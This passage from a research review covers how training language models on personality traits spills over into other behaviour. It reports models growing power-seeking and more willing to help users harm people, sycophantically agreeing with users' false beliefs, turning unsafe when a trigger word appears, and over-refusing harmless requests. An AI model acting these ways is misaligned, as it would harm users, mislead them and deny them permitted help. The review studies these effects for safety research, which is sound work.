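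The second row shows a limit of any forecast based on correlations. A correlation is the same in both directions, but spillover often isn't. Making a model more honest and humble made it less narcissistic, while making it more narcissistic barely affected its honesty. When Hunter and colleagues forecast each effect from the effect in the opposite direction, ρ was only .18 for fine-tuning but .56 for reinforcement learning, so how symmetrical spillover is depends on the training method.

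The effects were also one-sided for spitefulness. Training for it raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and power-seeking by 0.43, but training for narcissism, power-seeking or acquiring resources barely changed spitefulness. If a single dark disposition produced all these traits, and training for any of them strengthened it, spitefulness should have risen each time.

The predictions from human psychology failed most clearly for cooperation. In people, cooperative behaviour goes with honesty-humility and agreeableness, but models trained to cooperate became less agreeable, more punitive and more willing to help users harm someone. Drift may explain part of this, since it increased harmful compliance in Qwen3.5-9B whatever the training target. The models may also have learned to cooperate with whoever was asking, which for an assistant is usually the user, even one who wants to sabotage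 a colleague.

Hunter and colleagues also looked for factors among 19 of the traits. They compared many altered versions of the same model, whereas earlier factor analyses compared separate models. They found nearly the same three factors in all three models.

| Factor | Traits with the strongest loadings |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism (.86), claiming superintelligence (.85), risk-taking (.83), power-seeking (.81), sycophancy (.73) |
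| Caring | Agreeableness (.88), caring about the user (.83), punitiveness (-.68) |
| Honesty | Honesty-humility (.92), cooperation (.78), rule-based ethics (.75) |

The short names are simplifications. The separation between caring and honesty resembles the human pattern, in which agreeableness and honesty-humility are related but distinct. Honesty-humility and narcissism are also separate here, whereas in people they are clearly opposed. But the method forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so it may exaggerate how separate they are.

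The study has other weaknesses. The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. Their examples of one trait inevitably contained hints of others, so some spillover may come from the examples rather than from how the model connects traits. But the researchers removed many questions that mixed traits, and a second judge agreed closely with the first.

Experiments on the Big Five have mixed results too. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, changed each trait in 14 models by adding a vector to their activations. Other traits changed, but not in the pattern that stability and plasticity would predict. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) tested how personality affects performance, such as whether a more open model solves problems better. The effects went in the direction expected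 from humans in 14 of 19 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least 14 matches only about 3% of the time.

The dark traits can rise together without every desirable trait falling. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that was trained on unsafe data and becomes unsafe when an invented word appears in its prompt. With the word present, all three dark triad scores rose to near the top of the scale, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fell. But extraversion rose, when it would have fallen if the traits lay on a single dimension from good to bad. In Kaufman and colleagues' human data, extraversion also had a slight positive correlation with the dark triad.

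### Warmer but less truthful

Developers would most like to improve kindness and honesty together. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote thousands of chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content, then fine-tuned five models on them. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief, it rose by 11 points, because the warm models agreed with them more often. The increase was also larger when users expressed sadness.

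Drift is an unlikely explanation, because two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as before or better, and the warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found a similar link without fine-tuning. In 9 of 13 models, the more agreeable the character a model was playing, the more it told users what they wanted to hear.

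This doesn't directly contradict the human correlations, because a model can sound warm without being kind and give a wrong answer without lying. Like the typists who make more errors when they hurry, the models may also show a trade-off that doesn't appear in comparisons between people.

### Personality as safety training

If giving a model good traits also improves its other behaviour, developers might make it safer by training its personality, without showing it any harmful requests. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, using 66 questionnaire statements such as "I insult people". They trained models to disagree with the statements even while an adversarial procedure altered the models' activations to push them towards agreeing.

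In Qwen3-8B, compliance with harmful requests fell to nearly zero, including when the requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Scores on knowledge and arithmetic tests hardly changed. The model also became more cautious, refusing 66% of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 53%. After a more conventional method, training on thousands of harmful requests, had made the model about equally safe, it refused 99% of these harmless requests.

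It is less clear that good character caused the improvement. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models to agree with the bad statements and disagree with the good ones. Harmful compliance eventually fell in those models too, and in models trained on shuffled answers or on irrelevant statements about things like art. If the models had refused because they had become more agreeable and conscientious, the reversed training should have made them more compliant. These other versions lost much more of their general ability, and a badly damaged model is of little use to a criminal. Training on sensible answers to personality statements therefore seems to do less damage, but something other than personality may produce much of the safety.

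Developers can also set a personality with a prompt. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) told models to be extremely high, extremely low or neutral on each Big Five trait. High conscientiousness raised scores on a test of rule-based ethics by 3.5 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 6.9 for Llama 3 70B, but slightly lowered them for Llama 4. Low conscientiousness lowered scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 points. High extraversion lowered truthfulness by 4.6 to 9.4 points, although in people high extraversion is part of the desirable end of the general factor of personality.

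The large losses are partly due to the wording of the prompts. The prompt for low conscientiousness told models to be extremely careless, negligent and lazy, and their general knowledge scores also dropped substantially, as one would expect from a model playing someone who doesn't try. A prompt that combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism lowered GPT-4.1's score on everyday moral questions by 26 points but its general knowledge score by less than 3. Prompting GPT-4.1 to be neutral on all five traits raised its truthfulness score by 3.9 points, with almost no loss of ability.
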